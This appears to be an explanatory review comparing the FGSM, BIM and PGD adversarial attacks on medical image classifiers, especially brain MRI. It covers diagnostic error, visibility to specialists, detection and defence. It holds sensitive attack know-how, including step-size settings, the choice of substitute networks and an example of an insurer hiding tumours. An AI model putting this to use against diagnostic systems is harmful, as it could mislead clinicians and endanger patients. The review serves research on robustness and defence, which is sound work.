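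Even if BIM's changes were fainter than FGSM's, BIM also did less harm, and an attacker can usually make an attack fainter by accepting less harm. A fair test would reduce FGSM's budget until its harm also fell to 18.21 points, then compare visibility. If harm grew in proportion to the budget, FGSM would need 60% of its original budget, which would raise its PSNR by about 4.4 decibels. BIM would have to beat FGSM's original PSNR by more than that to be fainter for the same harm. Harm rarely grows so evenly, so 4.4 decibels is only an illustration, but the abstract's conclusion needs a comparison of this kind and the abstract does not report one.

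The claim about defence has a different problem, which is that the abstract doesn't make clear whether Jaswal and colleagues measured the accuracies before or after adversarial training. In this step, they added images from each attack to the training data. The abstract describes FGSM as causing an "accuracy drop", which suggests that the accuracies were measured before training on these images. In that case, they are not evidence about defence. If they were measured afterwards, the network was most accurate against BIM, which would make BIM the easiest of the three to defend against.

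BIM trailed FGSM by 12 points here, which is also a warning sign. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to check that iterative attacks do better than single-step ones, because a worse result often means that the iterative attack contains an error. Another possible cause is that BIM's steps added up to no more than the budget, as they did in the two medical comparisons of BIM and PGD described earlier. In that case, many pixels may have stopped short of their limits, which alone could make BIM both fainter and weaker.

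### Stronger attacks leave a clearer trace

The opposing argument is that a detector can look for signs of an attack inside the classifier, even if the pixels look normal. The network converts each scan into features, the internal numbers from which its last layer calculates the probability of each diagnosis. An attack changes the diagnosis by changing those features, so the detector can look for features unlike those of clean scans.

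Attacks that run for a fixed number of steps continue after the diagnosis has flipped. They may, for example, cut the probability of the correct label from 10% to 0.01%, which raises the loss from 2.30 to 9.21. The diagnosis is already wrong by then, but the larger change in the network's outputs tends to push the features further from their clean values. Attacks that raise the loss more will probably push the features further.

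*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* offers a reason why the trace should be especially clear in medical images. The deeper layers of a network respond to large parts of an ordinary photograph, so a small distortion blends in. In a medical image they often respond only to a small region, so the same distortion stands out. When the researchers mapped which regions influenced each prediction, they found that altering a photograph of a cat moved the network's focus from the cat's ear to its face, while altering medical images moved it from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The medical images showed eyes, chests and skin, and most of the detectors tested on them separated BIM and PGD images from clean ones better than they separated FGSM images.

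Research on brain MRI offers some support. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) tests for attacks by adding random noise to a scan and checking whether the classifier's prediction shifts. With one network, this test caught 98.3% of BIM and PGD images and 95.2% of FGSM images. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) found that larger perturbations were easier to detect, and that the faint ones that escaped detection did less harm.

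But a "stronger" attack can mean one with a larger budget or one with a better algorithm. Joel and colleagues drew their conclusion from raising the budget, which does not show whether BIM is easier to detect than FGSM at the same budget. In their brain MRI results, the order of the attacks changed from one detector to another.

A weak attack can also seem hard to detect because it often fails. On the skin photographs in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, FGSM left about 30% of diagnoses correct, while BIM and PGD left less than 1%. A hypothetical detector might flag 90% of altered images when the attack has changed the diagnosis and 50% when it has not. It would flag 90% of images from an attack that always succeeds but only 77% from one that succeeds two times in three, even though it detects successful attacks at the same rate in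 both cases.

### Settings matter more than names

Ian Goodfellow, Alexey Kurakin and Aleksander Mądry, who led the FGSM, BIM and PGD papers described earlier, all co-wrote the guidance by Carlini and colleagues. They write that FGSM was never meant to be a strong test of robustness, and that BIM and PGD are so alike that running both is less useful than running one of them alongside a different kind of attack.

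In their experience, different settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude. To check that an attack has run long enough, they suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether it succeeds more often. For photographs and a budget of 8/255, they say attacks that change pixels by one grey level per step generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps. The medical studies described earlier used 10 to 40 steps, and some used larger steps relative to the budget. PGD's effect in the brain tumour tests by Deem and colleagues also depended on its settings.

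This guidance is about how to test defences, so it supports the argument about noticeability only indirectly. Feinman and colleagues tested that argument more directly by running BIM with two stopping rules. One version stopped at the classifier's first wrong answer, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. They scored their detector by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. Some of the harmless images had random noise added.

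| Images | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average length of perturbation | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | FGSM | 5.87% | 6.22 | 90.57% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | BIM, stops early | 0.00% | 2.62 | 97.23% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | BIM, continues | 0.00% | 5.37 | 82.06% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | FGSM | 7.03% | 2.74 | 72.23% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | BIM, stops early | 0.57% | 0.48 | 81.05% |
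| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | BIM, continues | 0.57% | 2.14 | 95.41% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | FGSM | 3.29% | 7.08 | 89.04% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | BIM, stops early | 0.00% | 0.83 | 82.12% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | BIM, continues | 0.00% | 6.56 | 99.91% |

The longer BIM was the hardest attack to detect on digits, FGSM on photographs and the early-stopping BIM on house numbers. On photographs, the early-stopping BIM was by far the faintest attack but was easier to detect than FGSM, so a faint change to the pixels can evidently leave a distinct trace inside the network.

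How easily an attack was noticed also depended on the kind of detector. Feinman and colleagues combined uncertainty, which measures how much the network's answer varies when random parts of the network are switched off, with density, which measures how closely an image's features resemble those of training images with the same label. On the photographs, the early-stopping BIM raised uncertainty above that of the original image in 83.4% of cases, but the longer BIM did so in only 4.0%. Density fell in 76.4% of cases with early stopping and 98.8% with the longer BIM. A detector that relied only on high uncertainty would probably miss most images from the longer attack, while one based on density would do well.

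These were not medical images, and an attack's name is still somewhat informative. FGSM has no step count or stopping rule to adjust, so its name and perturbation budget describe it fairly well.

### Four questions that divide the views

The three answers are partly compatible, since a detector can easily flag a change that a radiologist cannot see. Where they conflict, the disagreement is over four questions.

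1. How much diagnostic error does each attack cause at the same budget? The comparison needs the same network and scans, and iterative attacks that have run until they stop improving. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing once the budget is large enough, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image solid grey.

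2. How visible is the change? If iteration itself makes attacks less noticeable, BIM and PGD should remain fainter than FGSM when all three cause the same amount of error.

3. How often does a detector catch the attacks that succeed? If stronger attacks leave a clearer trace, most detectors should catch successful BIM and PGD images more often than successful FGSM images. If settings matter more, the order should change with the stopping rule and the detector.

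4. How well does a defence hold against an attacker who expects it? Carlini and colleagues consider tests against unsuspecting attackers to be "of very limited utility". They also warn that testing a network only with the attack used in its training is likely to overstate its resistance, a risk with the attack-specific training that Jaswal and colleagues used. An attacker who knows the system can choose whichever attack works on a given scan, so a scan should count as safe only if the classifier gets it right under all of them. If a single network produced all three of Jaswal and colleagues' scores, its accuracy by that standard could be anywhere from about 25% to 67.62%, depending on how often the attacks succeeded on the same scans.

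## How much diagnostic error each attack causes

With the same network, scans and perturbation budget, BIM and PGD usually cause more wrong diagnoses than FGSM. The difference can be very large on brain MRI. FGSM can still cause more errors if the iterative attacks can't change the scans enough, and the ranking is much less clear when the attacker has to compute the perturbation on a different network from the one being attacked.

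### A matched comparison on brain MRI

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from Joel and colleagues. They trained VGG16, a widely used 16-layer network, on their 4,000 brain lesions and kept about a third for testing. BIM and PGD each took ten steps, of ε/10 for BIM and ε/4 for PGD. The network classified 93.64% of the unaltered lesions correctly, and its accuracy under attack was as follows:

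| Budget (ε) | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 77.27% | 64.24% | 61.36% |
| 0.002 | 56.36% | 29.02% | 24.32% |
| 0.004 | 43.03% | 6.44% | 6.36% |
| 0.006 | 40.38% | 6.36% | 6.36% |

The budgets are on the study's own pixel scale, so they can be compared safely only within the study. BIM and PGD each did more harm at a budget of 0.002 than FGSM did at 0.006. FGSM would need a budget of roughly 0.0018 to match the harm PGD did at 0.001 (interpolated between the first two rows).

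The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,320 lesions. With that many lesions, chance variation would change an accuracy by less than 3 percentage points either way, so the gap between FGSM and the iterative attacks is far too large to be due to sampling. BIM and PGD were much closer, differing by 62 lesions at a budget of 0.002 and by one at 0.004.

The lowest accuracy in the table, 6.36% under PGD, is exactly 100% minus the original 93.64%. An attack that pushes every image away from its correct label should be able to reach 0%, because the images the network already got wrong would stay wrong. PGD appears to have reversed every answer, including the 84 that were wrong, which became right. This would happen if the software pushed each image away from the network's own prediction instead of the correct label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio,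 2016) recommended this practice for testing. If so, 6.36% is the lowest accuracy possible, and the attack could lower accuracy by at most 87.28 points. At the largest budget, FGSM caused 61% of that loss.

PGD could change the diagnosis of the most vulnerable fifth of the test lesions with budgets below 0.0006. When Joel and colleagues excluded these lesions, accuracy on the remaining unaltered images rose to 98.82%, so roughly 70 of the network's 84 errors on unaltered images were in the excluded fifth. At very small budgets, then, an attack mostly changes answers that the network was already close to getting wrong, and results at larger budgets are more informative about the attacks themselves.

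### Why FGSM levels off

Doubling FGSM's perturbation budget from 0.001 to 0.002 lowered the MRI network's accuracy by 21 percentage points. Doubling it again lowered accuracy by another 13 points, and the last increase, from 0.004 to 0.006, lowered it by less than 3. PGD had reversed every diagnosis by then, so FGSM's smaller gains were not due to a shortage of vulnerable scans.

The cause is FGSM's single gradient. A larger budget carries every pixel further in the same direction, even where the extra movement lowers the loss. In the two-pixel example from earlier, FGSM changes both pixels by the same fraction t of the budget, and the loss changes by

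J = 1.45t − 2t²

This rises to a peak of 0.26 at t = 0.36, returns to zero at t = 0.73 and ends at −0.55. FGSM would have done better with about a third of its budget. In principle, an iterative attacker avoids this problem, because every image allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. FGSM can't choose a smaller perturbation because it always uses the full budget.

As the budget grows, some diagnoses in a test set flip early and stay flipped, some never flip in that direction, and some flip and then flip back. Accuracy levels off when about as many diagnoses flip back as newly flip. Attacks on photographs show the same pattern. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM cut a network's accuracy to 40.7% with a budget of 2 grey levels and to 36.7% with 16, so a budget eight times as large lowered accuracy by only four more points. In their tests, a single step towards the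 label to which the network gave the lowest probability cut accuracy to 27.2% with 8 levels but only to 29.5% with 16, so the larger budget made this attack slightly weaker.

### Smaller gaps on CT scans and mammograms

Joel and colleagues repeated the experiment on 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans and 1,696 lesions from mammograms, again asking the network whether each was cancerous. The attacks ranked in the same order, but the gaps were much smaller:

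| Images | Unaltered | Budget (ε) | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.41% | 0.001 | 51.98% | 44.99% | 41.84% |
| CT | 75.41% | 0.004 | 31.12% | 25.87% | 25.64% |
| Mammograms | 76.43% | 0.001 | 46.96% | 46.07% | 45.36% |
| Mammograms | 76.43% | 0.004 | 24.46% | 23.93% | 23.93% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.004, FGSM trailed PGD by 36.7 points on MRI, 5.5 on CT and 0.5 on mammograms, where the gap amounts to about three lesions.

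Part of the explanation is that the CT and mammogram networks started at about 75% accuracy, so reversing every answer would lower their accuracy by only 51 to 53 points, compared with 87 for the MRI network. But FGSM also came closer to the maximum loss on CT and mammograms. At a perturbation size of 0.004, it caused 58% of the possible loss on MRI, 87% on CT and 98% on mammograms.

There are at least two possible reasons. The loss may be closer to linear around the CT and mammogram images, so the first gradient stays accurate for longer and all three attacks produce nearly the same image. Alternatively, these less accurate networks may have been unsure about more of their images, so even a crude perturbation was enough to change the prediction. The study does not report how often the gradient changes sign, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart. FGSM was a good substitute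 for PGD on the mammograms but a poor one on MRI, and a researcher who ran only FGSM could not have known which case applied.

### Other tests with full access to the network

Yinusa and Faezipour, in *A multi-layered defense against adversarial attacks in brain tumor classification* (2025), also attacked a VGG16 network, one that sorted brain MRI slices into three tumour types and no tumour. They used a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, and gave PGD ten steps of 0.002, which add up to twice the budget. Before they added any defence, accuracy fell from 96% to 32% under FGSM and 13% under PGD. The scans came from the Kaggle mixture that Vangala and colleagues audited, so the 96% may be inflated, but this is less likely to explain the 19-point gap between the attacks because both faced the same network.

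Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska found that BIM and PGD changed 93% to 100% of the predictions that had been correct before the attack, while FGSM changed 71%. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.001 to 0.01. These figures combine three networks and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI), so the results for MRI alone could differ.

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared FGSM and PGD on five networks, using chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. PGD took 20 steps of ε/10. Average accuracy was lower under PGD than under FGSM in all 15 combinations of network and image type. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points, for a plain five-layer network on skin images, to 32.5 points, for ResNet-50 on retinal scans.

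They also trained each network ten times on different splits of the data, which few attack studies do. On skin images, ResNet-50 averaged 49.1% under FGSM and 43.6% under PGD, but the standard deviations across the ten runs were 7 and 15 points. A researcher who trained that network once could easily have found the opposite order. Joel and colleagues report only one network for each kind of image. Their 37-point gap on MRI would probably remain if the network were retrained, but the difference of a few points between BIM and PGD might not.

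The choice of network can matter more than the choice of attack. On chest X-rays, the five-layer network and ResNet-50 were about equally accurate on unaltered images, but under the same PGD budget the five-layer network kept 88.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 0.8%.

### How FGSM can appear to do the most harm

A few studies rank FGSM as the most harmful attack. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, a study of chest X-rays, reports its largest drops for one of three classifiers, 54% under FGSM and 52.6% under PGD, but PGD did more harm to the other two. A difference that small could come from chance. The 12-point lead that Jaswal and colleagues found for FGSM over BIM needs an explanation other than chance, which may be that BIM, an iterative attack, could not use its whole perturbation budget.

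In the MRI experiment with a budget of 0.001, BIM took ten steps of 0.0001, so no pixel could move by more than 0.001 and the budget never limited the changes. If the researchers had kept those steps but raised the budget to 0.004, BIM would have produced exactly the same images and the same accuracy, 64.24%. FGSM would have used the full 0.004 and reduced accuracy to 43.03%. The paper would then have reported FGSM as more harmful by 21 points, although properly run BIM is more harmful by 37 points on the same network.

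The same reasoning applies to the other budgets and image types. This table shows what BIM would have achieved with a stated budget of 0.004 if its ten steps had covered only part of the distance:

| Images | BIM, a quarter of the distance | BIM, half the distance | BIM, full distance | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 64.24% | 29.02% | 6.44% | 43.03% |
| CT | 44.99% | 27.74% | 25.87% | 31.12% |
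| Mammograms | 46.07% | 28.57% | 23.93% | 24.46% |

On MRI and CT, BIM still causes more error than FGSM when its steps add up to half the perturbation budget, but less when they add up to a quarter. On mammograms, it causes less even at half. A modest shortfall is therefore enough to reverse the order where FGSM works nearly as well as the iterative attacks, but on a network like the MRI one the shortfall must be severe. BIM's steps added up to exactly the budget here, and it did not fall behind FGSM on any of the three image types.

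Severe shortfalls are easy to create by accident. If the software uses a fixed step size for BIM, raising ε has no further effect on the attack beyond a certain point. FGSM's step grows automatically with ε. One warning sign is that accuracy under an iterative attack stops falling well above its floor while accuracy under FGSM continues to fall. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on default settings when testing a new defence, since developers have tuned those settings only against existing defences.

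### Attacks computed on a different network

In a black-box attack, the method that does the most damage to the substitute network is not always the most effective against the target network.

In a classic test, Kurakin and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred between four networks trained to recognise photographs. They altered 1,000 photographs by up to 16 grey levels per pixel, kept those that fooled the network used to compute the attack, and counted how many also fooled another network. This transfer rate was 47% to 59% for FGSM and 30% to 46% for BIM. They suggested that iterative attacks adapt too closely to the details of one network, and concluded that single-step attacks are the best choice for an attacker without access to the target network.

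That conclusion depends partly on counting only images that had already fooled the original network. FGSM fooled that network less often than BIM did, so the FGSM images that passed this filter were probably easier targets to begin with. Without the filter, the error rate on the second network averaged about 51% for FGSM and 46% for BIM, a difference of 5 points instead of 15. The filtered figure is appropriate for an attacker who can discard failed images, while the unfiltered one is more relevant to an attacker who needs to alter a particular patient's scan.

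Deem and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for brain tumours. They built seven classifiers from three families:

- BrainNet is based on ResNet, whose layers have shortcuts that carry information past them unchanged.
- The three BrainNeXt networks are based on ResNeXt, which splits each block of layers into many parallel paths.
- The three Dilation networks add filters that skip pixels to cover a wider area of the scan.

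They computed attacks on each of these, and on an unrelated network called DenseNet, and then tried them on one member of each family. FGSM's budget went up to 0.05, while PGD's stayed at 0.03, with steps of either ε divided by their number or a larger ε/4. The table gives the lowest accuracies they reported for attacks computed on another network:

| Attack | Budget (ε) | Steps | BrainNet | Dilation, spacing of 3 |
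|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.05 | 1 | 64.19% | 59.98% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 10 of 0.003 | 64.31% | 61.09% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 20 of 0.0075 | 58.36% | 60.35% |

With three fifths of the budget, PGD did about as much harm as FGSM, or somewhat more. At an equal budget of 0.03, FGSM left the Dilation network with accuracy somewhere between 63% and 70%, so PGD's advantage was roughly 3 to 10 points. That lead is much smaller than in the MRI experiment with full access, but it does not support the idea that single-step attacks transfer better.

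The larger PGD steps lowered BrainNet's accuracy by another 6 points and the Dilation network's by less than 1. With about 400 scans in the attack set, each accuracy could vary by 5 points either way by chance, so these results only suggest that the step rule has an effect. The rows with different step sizes also have different numbers of steps.

The choice of substitute network made a far bigger difference, so an attacker would gain more from guessing the right kind of network than from switching between FGSM and PGD. Under the strongest PGD setting, BrainNet and the Dilation network kept more than 88% accuracy when the attack came from a BrainNeXt network, compared with about 60% when it came from networks more similar to them. Attacks computed on DenseNet lowered their accuracy by roughly 22% to 30%, while the largest BrainNeXt network lost only about 0.1% to FGSM attacks from DenseNet.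 Deem and colleagues think that ResNet and Dilation networks share weaknesses because they process images in similar ways, and that BrainNeXt's parallel paths give it more varied features.

The networks' vulnerability also depended on how the training scans were prepared. All the accuracies in the table come from networks trained on scans shrunk from 512 by 512 pixels to 160 by 160, without augmentation (adding randomly flipped and rotated copies to the training data). These networks still did well on unaltered scans but were the most vulnerable to attack. Deem and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine detail and variety in the training images. They did not train networks on full-sized scans without augmentation, so their results cannot show whether omitting it increases vulnerability as much at full size.

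### Missed tumours and false alarms

Accuracy does not distinguish a missed tumour, which can delay treatment, from a false alarm, which can lead to unnecessary tests or surgery. Carlini and colleagues point out that only one kind of error matters in some settings, such as malware detection, where the defender may only care about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

Few of these studies report missed disease and false alarms separately for each attack. Deem and colleagues left out scans without tumours, so their networks could confuse tumour types but not miss a tumour or raise a false alarm. Joel and colleagues combined both kinds of error in their attack results, as did Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN Based Medical Diagnostics* considers missed disease separately, but it tests PGD and several types of random noise, not FGSM.

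Yinusa and Faezipour are an exception, because they give the precision and recall for each class. Recall is the share of scans in a class that the network labels correctly, and precision is the share of the network's answers for a class that are right. Together with the number of scans in each class, these are enough to estimate the different errors, assuming that the attacked scans were the same 1,143 that the researchers used to measure the original accuracy:

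| Error | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour labelled "no tumour" (of 831 tumour scans) | 1% | 10% | 13% |
| Tumour given the wrong type (of 831 tumour scans) | 4% | 71% | 83% |
| Healthy scan labelled as a tumour (of 312 healthy scans) | 1% | 37% | 65% |

Most of the errors were confusion between tumour types. Recall fell most for pituitary tumours, from 95% to 6% under FGSM and to almost zero under PGD. Under PGD, the network got the full diagnosis right on only 13% of the scans, but it was still right about whether there was a tumour on about 73%. Under FGSM, it was right about this on about 83%.

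PGD caused more of all three kinds of error than FGSM. Its false-alarm rate was 28 percentage points higher, but its missed-tumour rate was only about 3 points higher. The network may have distinguished tumour from no-tumour scans partly by traces of their source in the mixed Kaggle dataset. If so, missed tumours could be more common on scans from a single hospital.

These estimates also depend on the attacks being untargeted, since the easiest wrong diagnosis to cause was usually another tumour type. An insurer using this attack to hide tumours would have succeeded on only about 13% of them, even though the network's overall error rate was 87%. An attack targeted at "no tumour" would probably succeed more often, but Yinusa and Faezipour did not test one.

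## How visible the perturbations are

At the same budget, FGSM nearly always changes a scan more than BIM or PGD does, so it scores worst on the usual measures of image similarity. This difference follows from how the attacks are calculated and does not show whether a radiologist would notice the changes. In a test on X-rays and retinal photographs, specialists missed most changes of one grey level and spotted most changes of two. Several brain MRI studies use budgets far above two grey levels, so the budget probably affects visibility more than the choice of attack does.

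### PSNR and the limit on FGSM's size

The mean squared error (MSE) of an altered scan is the average squared change per pixel:

MSE = (1/n) Σ δᵢ²

where n is the number of pixels and δᵢ the change to pixel i. Its square root is the RMS change. PSNR puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. For brightness values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE)

in decibels (dB). Halving the change to every pixel adds about 6 dB.

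No pixel can change by more than ε, so each squared difference is at most ε², and so is their mean, the MSE. FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε, so its MSE is ε² and its PSNR is −20 log₁₀ ε. BIM and PGD have the same PSNR if they also change every pixel by ε, and a higher PSNR if they change any pixel by less.

The table compares FGSM with an attack whose RMS change is 0.76ε. BIM produced a change of this size in the two-pixel example when its steps added up to exactly the budget.

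| Budget (ε) | Grey levels | PSNR, every pixel moved by ε | PSNR, RMS change of 0.76ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1.0 | 48.0 dB | 50.3 dB |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 40.0 dB | 42.4 dB |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 30.5 dB | 32.8 dB |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 26.0 dB | 28.4 dB |

Leaving a quarter of the budget unused gains only 2.4 dB, while cutting the budget from 0.03 to 0.01 gains 9.5 dB.

FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged if its gradient is exactly zero, or if it is already black and the step would darken it. If a quarter of the pixels stay unchanged, FGSM's PSNR rises by about 1.2 dB. An iterative attack might move some of those pixels at a later step, and could then change the scan slightly more than FGSM.

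Apart from these cases, BIM cannot measure as more visible than FGSM by MSE or PSNR when both attacks have the same budget. If Jaswal and colleagues used one budget for all three attacks, their finding on noticeability could not have gone the other way. Only the size of the gap is informative, because it shows how much of the budget BIM left unused.

Comparing the attacks at equal harm is more useful. In the MRI experiment by Joel and colleagues, FGSM would have needed about 1.8 times PGD's smallest budget to do the same harm. The study's unusual pixel scale does not affect this ratio. A change 1.8 times as large lowers FGSM's PSNR by about 5 dB, and PGD's advantage would be greater if it changed some pixels by less than its full budget. So on that network, an attacker with full access could use PGD to do the same harm with a fainter change.

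### SSIM on X-rays, eye photographs and tissue images

PSNR ignores where the changes fall. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images, and software then averages the results over the whole image. For one patch,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C)(2σ₁₂ + D) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C)(σ₁² + σ₂² + D)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the patch's average brightness in the original and altered images, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which is high when the two patches get brighter and darker in the same places. C and D are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on a 0 to 1 scale. Identical patches score 1.

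*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) measured SSIM for FGSM and PGD on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and microscope images of lymph node tissue, but not on brain MRI. The budgets ran from 0.01 to 0.06 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to 0.005 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM had a lower average SSIM than PGD on all three types of image.

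They attribute this to PGD optimising the size of a perturbation as well as its effect, but the PGD formula in their paper has no term for size. Like the standard version, it raises the loss and clips whatever exceeds the budget. More likely, the gradient kept changing sign at some pixels, so their values moved back and forth and finished short of the limit. There were enough steps to reach it, since 20 steps of 0.01 add up to more than three times the largest budget.

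The study also shows that PSNR is a poor guide to harm. Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which leaves its MSE, and so its PSNR, unchanged apart from any clipping. They measured the effect by AUC, which for the retinal photographs is the chance that the network ranks an eye that needs referral above one that does not. At a budget of 0.02 on their scale, FGSM cut AUC from 0.86 on unaltered photographs to 0.44, but the shuffled version cut it only to 0.85.

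These black-box attacks complicate the comparison of visibility at equal harm. On the retinal photographs, FGSM with a budget of 0.01 and PGD with a budget of 0.02 both lowered AUC to 0.56. At that level of harm, PGD would be as faint as FGSM only if its RMS change were at most half its budget. On the X-rays and tissue images, the two attacks did similar harm at equal budgets of up to 0.03, so PGD's higher SSIM there came closer to showing that it is less visible for the same harm.

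The lead authors also judged visibility by eye, with some of the original and altered images side by side. At 0.02 on their scale, or about 2.6 grey levels, the changes were subtle but already visible in the X-rays, and almost imperceptible in the retinal and tissue images. They became noticeable in those images at larger budgets. Bortsova and colleagues say that differences in colour, contrast, resolution and uniformity between the types of image could explain this. They add that there is no accepted SSIM threshold for when a change becomes invisible, and recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

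### Black backgrounds, display windows and rounding

Similarity scores need extra care on brain MRI because a slice can contain a lot of black background. If the gradient is positive at about half of the pixels that are exactly 0, FGSM raises that half to ε and leaves the rest black, which makes a fine speckle around the head.

This speckle affects PSNR and SSIM very differently. Suppose FGSM with ε = 0.03 perturbs two patches, one of black background and one of tissue with a mean brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In each patch, the gradient is positive at half the pixels, in no particular pattern.

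| Patch | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 30.5 dB | 0.96 |
| Black background | 33.5 dB | 0.25 |

PSNR shows less change in the background than in the tissue, because half the background pixels stayed the same. SSIM shows far more change in the background, because the original patch had no structure and the altered one does. In a slice that is 40% background, the average SSIM would be about 0.67, even though the tissue scores 0.96. A tight crop around a lesion, like those Joel and colleagues used, would score much higher under the same attack. SSIM values from two MRI studies are therefore hard to compare unless the images contain similar amounts of background. The speckle is also more exposed when preprocessing sets the background to exactly 0, because this removes faint scanner noise that would otherwise hide some of it.

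The display window also affects how visible a perturbation is to a radiologist. The window is the range of stored brightness values that the screen spreads from black to white, and a narrower one increases contrast. With ε = 0.01, a pixel changes by about 2.6 grey levels in the file, but a window covering a quarter of the full range increases this to about 10 levels on the screen, equivalent to a 12 dB drop in PSNR. A window whose lower end is above ε hides the perturbation in the background, which appears solid black instead of speckled.

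Saving an altered scan as an ordinary 8-bit image can erase or enlarge the smallest perturbations, because the file stores only whole grey levels. If the clean pixel was a whole number, a change of less than half a level (about 0.002) disappears. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska attacked brain MRI with budgets as small as 0.001. On a 0 to 1 scale that is about a quarter of a level, so saving in 8 bits could erase the attack completely. At ε = 0.002, the change is 0.51 of a level and rounds up to a full level, which nearly doubles the perturbation.

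Rounding can also affect the three attacks differently. At ε = 0.004, FGSM moves each pixel by 1.02 levels, which rounds to one level in the saved file. If BIM moves a pixel by only 0.4ε, or 0.41 of a level, rounding returns it to its original value. Researchers who calculate accuracy before saving the images but show readers the saved files would be testing two different perturbations.

This holds exactly only if the clean pixels start at whole levels. Resizing a scan usually leaves them between levels, and a change of a quarter of a level would then push about a quarter of the pixels over a rounding boundary. Files with more bits preserve much smaller changes. A 12-bit file has 4,096 levels, so a budget of 0.001 is about four levels.

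### What people notice

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, tested how well similarity scores match human judgement. They altered 12 photographs with six attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD, at five strengths each. Eighteen people compared the 360 altered images with the originals and rated each change on a five-point scale from imperceptible to very annoying. SSIM correlated with the average ratings at 0.936, and the best-performing score, MAD (most apparent distortion), at 0.977.

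These correlations tell us less about how visible faint perturbations are. The images ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged, and a score can rank images well across that range without separating a change that people just notice from one they just miss. The photographs also lacked the large black areas that distort SSIM on MRI.

The experiment does not rank the attacks, because Fezza and colleagues chose each attack's settings to cover the full range of visibility. The largest budget was 0.4 for FGSM, 1.4 for PGD and 3 for BIM. A budget of 3 is larger than the whole brightness range, even on a scale from −1 to 1, so it cannot have limited BIM, and BIM's step settings must have determined how much the pixel values changed.

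In *Robust convolutional neural networks against adversarial attacks on medical images* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2022), medical specialists looked at 100 pairs of images and decided whether the two images in each pair were the same. In half the pairs, the images were identical. The other half paired an original with a version altered by PGD, using 20 steps of ε/4. The paper gives budgets (ε) of 1 and 2 without a unit, but these make sense only as grey levels.

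| Pairs that specialists judged correctly | Chest X-rays | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by up to 1 level | 4% | 19% |
| Altered by up to 2 levels | 92% | 92% |
| Identical | 100% | 98% to 99% |

The specialists made few errors on identical pairs, so they were not simply guessing "different". On the retinal photographs, they spotted changes more often in eyes without macular degeneration (32% at one level) than in eyes with it (6%), possibly because a healthy retina has less texture to hide the noise. If PGD used its full budget, the specialists began to see most changes somewhere between 48 and 42 dB.

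Shi and colleagues found changes of two levels easy to spot in retinal images, while Bortsova and colleagues found changes of 2.6 levels almost imperceptible. The two studies used images of different sizes. Shi and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it came from specialists, whereas the other was the informal judgement of a few researchers. In both studies, viewers could compare the altered image with the original, which makes changes easier to spot than in a clinic, where a radiologist sees the altered scan without the original.

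*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* comes closer to that situation, although with bird photographs and members of the public.

The 2025 paper includes a survey in which 330 people each looked at 50 images and judged whether each had been altered. They did poorly with perturbations of one and two grey levels, but identified more than half of the altered images at four levels and over 80% at eight. They had some help, since they saw examples beforehand and each set contained several versions of the same photograph.

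Researchers often call perturbations invisible without testing people. Kurakin and colleagues limited most of their experiments to 16 grey levels because viewers would perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Deem and colleagues describe PGD on brain MRI as "visually imperceptible" at a budget of 7.7 grey levels, but report no reader test, PSNR or SSIM. If MRI resembles the X-rays and retinal photographs, a specialist comparing the image with the original would probably see a change of that size. Switching from FGSM to an iterative attack would not hide the change, because raising the PSNR by 2.4 dB would still leave it about 9 dB below the level at which specialists spotted 92% of changes.

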